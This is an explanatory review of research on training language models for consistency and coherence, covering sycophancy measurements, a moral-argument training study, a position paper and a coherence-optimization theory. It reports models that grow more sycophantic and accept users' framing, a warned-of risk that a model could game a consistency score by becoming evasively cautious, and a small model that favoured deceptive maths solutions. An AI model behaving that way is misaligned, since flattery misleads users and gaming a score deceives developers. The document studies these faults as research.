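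The effect of the training also depends on the model's starting point. Earlier researchers had used training with misleading hints to make ordinary models less sycophantic. The models in the new experiments were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned to imitate often were too. The increase was also concentrated in models without the usual chatbot training. In two such Llama models, sycophancy rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but it hardly changed in the chatbot versions. Deliberately damaged models may also be a poor guide to faults that arise naturally.

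### Rewarding good moral arguments

The Google DeepMind study *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model, on 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels. The researchers hoped that a model that learned to argue well about moral problems would also judge them well. For each dilemma, a logic program confirmed that the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both, which ruled out an easy compromise.

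Nobody supplied correct verdicts for the training. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then compared all 28 pairs, judging each in both orders, and a comparison counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order. The training rewarded the arguments that won. The verdicts also became more consistent, but this was a by-product, because the reward was for the quality of the arguments.

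The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. On 15,000 pairs that people had rated, it picked the same argument in both orders about two thirds of the time, and in 78.5% of those cases its pick was the argument people preferred. After the model had gone through two rounds of training, the researchers tested it on new moral problems.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
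| Clears both parties to a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Reordering changed the model's verdicts less than half as often as before (first row), but the model still cleared both parties to a quarrel almost as often, accepted users' assumptions more readily and understood fables slightly less well. A developer who measured only the effect of reordering might have concluded that the model had become a much steadier moral judge.

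The model used "must" and "should" far more than before, and used words of concession such as "though" less. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to build on is the one the user supplied. That would explain why the model became both more decisive and easier to lead.

Training made the model more consistent at giving moral verdicts but less consistent at judging arguments. When it compared other people's arguments, its choice changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. ArbitrageForecaster's improvements were similarly limited.

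The researchers also reduced the effect of reordering without training, by putting four examples in the prompt. Randomly chosen examples lowered the share of changed verdicts to 4.3% but left the model slightly more sycophantic than before. Carefully chosen examples lowered the share to 2.1% and reduced sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. If four random examples in a prompt can produce more consistency than the training did, this kind of consistency can't require much moral understanding.

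The study trained one small model, and only once in each version of the experiment, so a repeat might give somewhat different figures. Two variations on the training produced the same gain in consistency and more sycophancy than the main version, which makes a fluke less likely. The model itself scored how often it accepted a user's framing, though a larger model that rescored the same answers also found an increase. The drop on fables was only 3.1 points, and each fable had a single approved moral. The study establishes that one common measure of consistency can improve a great deal while other signs of good judgment stay flat or decline. It leaves open whether rewarding consistency directly would make a moral judge worse, and whether a much stronger model would respond the same way.

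### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise models for consistency anyway. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it can miss a model that praises an essay when the user says they wrote it and criticises the same essay when they say they didn't. Scoring both responses together can discourage this inconsistency.

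They propose adding such a score to ordinary training. In the simplest version, a pair of answers scores 0 if consistent and −1 if not, and the developer chooses how much weight to give this score relative to the usual objective. They think this is practical because recognising that two answers conflict is easier than writing a good answer to each. A language model could do much of the checking.

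Pres and colleagues warn that a model could score well on consistency by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They therefore want developers to combine consistency training with training on correct answers or on ratings of helpfulness. They also accept that consistency training might make a model too rigid, and they cite Africa and Mani's finding on sycophancy.

Their case is strong when the rest of the training can use correct answers. On disputed moral questions, it would have to use human opinions instead, and the consistency score would make the model apply those opinions more consistently without correcting them. That may still be worth having. If two flatmates describe the same quarrel to a chatbot, it is fairer for both to hear the same verdict than for each to hear what they want, even if the verdict is open to question. A predictable adviser is also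 easier for others to examine and criticise.

A more ambitious claim is that coherence can make a model more accurate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. This equals the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it.

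They illustrate this with sauces. Suppose we are guessing what someone puts on burgers and on fries, and a model gives these probabilities:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Another sauce on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Even with a perfectly informed model, the most coherent set of answers isn't always the one with the most correct answers on average. In this example, the most coherent pair is mayonnaise for both burgers and fries, which has a 30% chance of being right. Answering each question separately would give mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, each with a 35% chance of being right. The coherent pair is more likely to be entirely correct (30% against 17.5%), but it contains fewer correct answers on average (0.6 against 0.7).

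Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that balances coherence against accuracy on questions whose answers are known. With 95% probability, the share of correct answers over the whole set of questions is at least

1 − √((4*D* + 11.5) / *N*).

*N* is the number of questions with known answers. *D* is the number of bits needed to describe the complete set of correct answers using the model's probabilities, so it rises as the model gives that set a lower probability. With 10,000 known answers and a *D* of 100, the method gets at least 80% right. With a *D* of 2,500, the formula guarantees nothing. Coherence therefore helps if the model already gives the correct answers, taken together, a high probability. A related theorem favours models whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that produces the correct answers, which is why the researchers recommend models trained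 on huge amounts of text.

The paper acknowledges that its result is a minimum for bad cases and that another method might do better in typical ones. It doesn't compare its method with the alternatives, and it offers only a conjecture to explain why maximising coherence can work with no known answers. For disputed moral questions, *N* is zero unless people first agree on some of the answers, and nobody can calculate *D* without knowing the rest.

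The experiments gave encouraging results on problems with known answers. A model with one billion parameters answered 100 school maths problems, then repeatedly answered them again while seeing some of its other answers. Its average accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, and on new problems from roughly 30% to 40%. In another experiment, a very small model rated honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard maths problems, all written by GPT-5. When it rated them one by one, it favoured the deceptive ones. But a deceptive solution to one problem can be harder to reconcile with correct solutions to several others. When the model took into account how well solutions to related problems fitted together, it favoured the honest ones.

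In early trials, some runs also settled on coherent but poor answers, and the researchers had to mix in answers that the model gave without seeing the others. After many rounds, the text sometimes became unnatural. The researchers recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to fall. In mathematics, a developer can detect a fall in accuracy with an answer key. A developer training a moral adviser has no answer key and could notice only that the prose had become strange.

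Qiu and colleagues also consider the objection that their method might settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that a pretrained model has learned so many facts that most such theories contradict some of them, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the best set of beliefs. This is a good reply for conspiracy theories, which usually make claims about events.

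It is less convincing for their moral example, the defence of slavery, which they say people came to reject because it was incoherent with universal human rights. Someone who believed in both could also have made their views coherent by deciding that rights weren't universal, as some defenders of slavery did. For a model trained mainly on those defenders' writings, that solution might have been the more predictable one.
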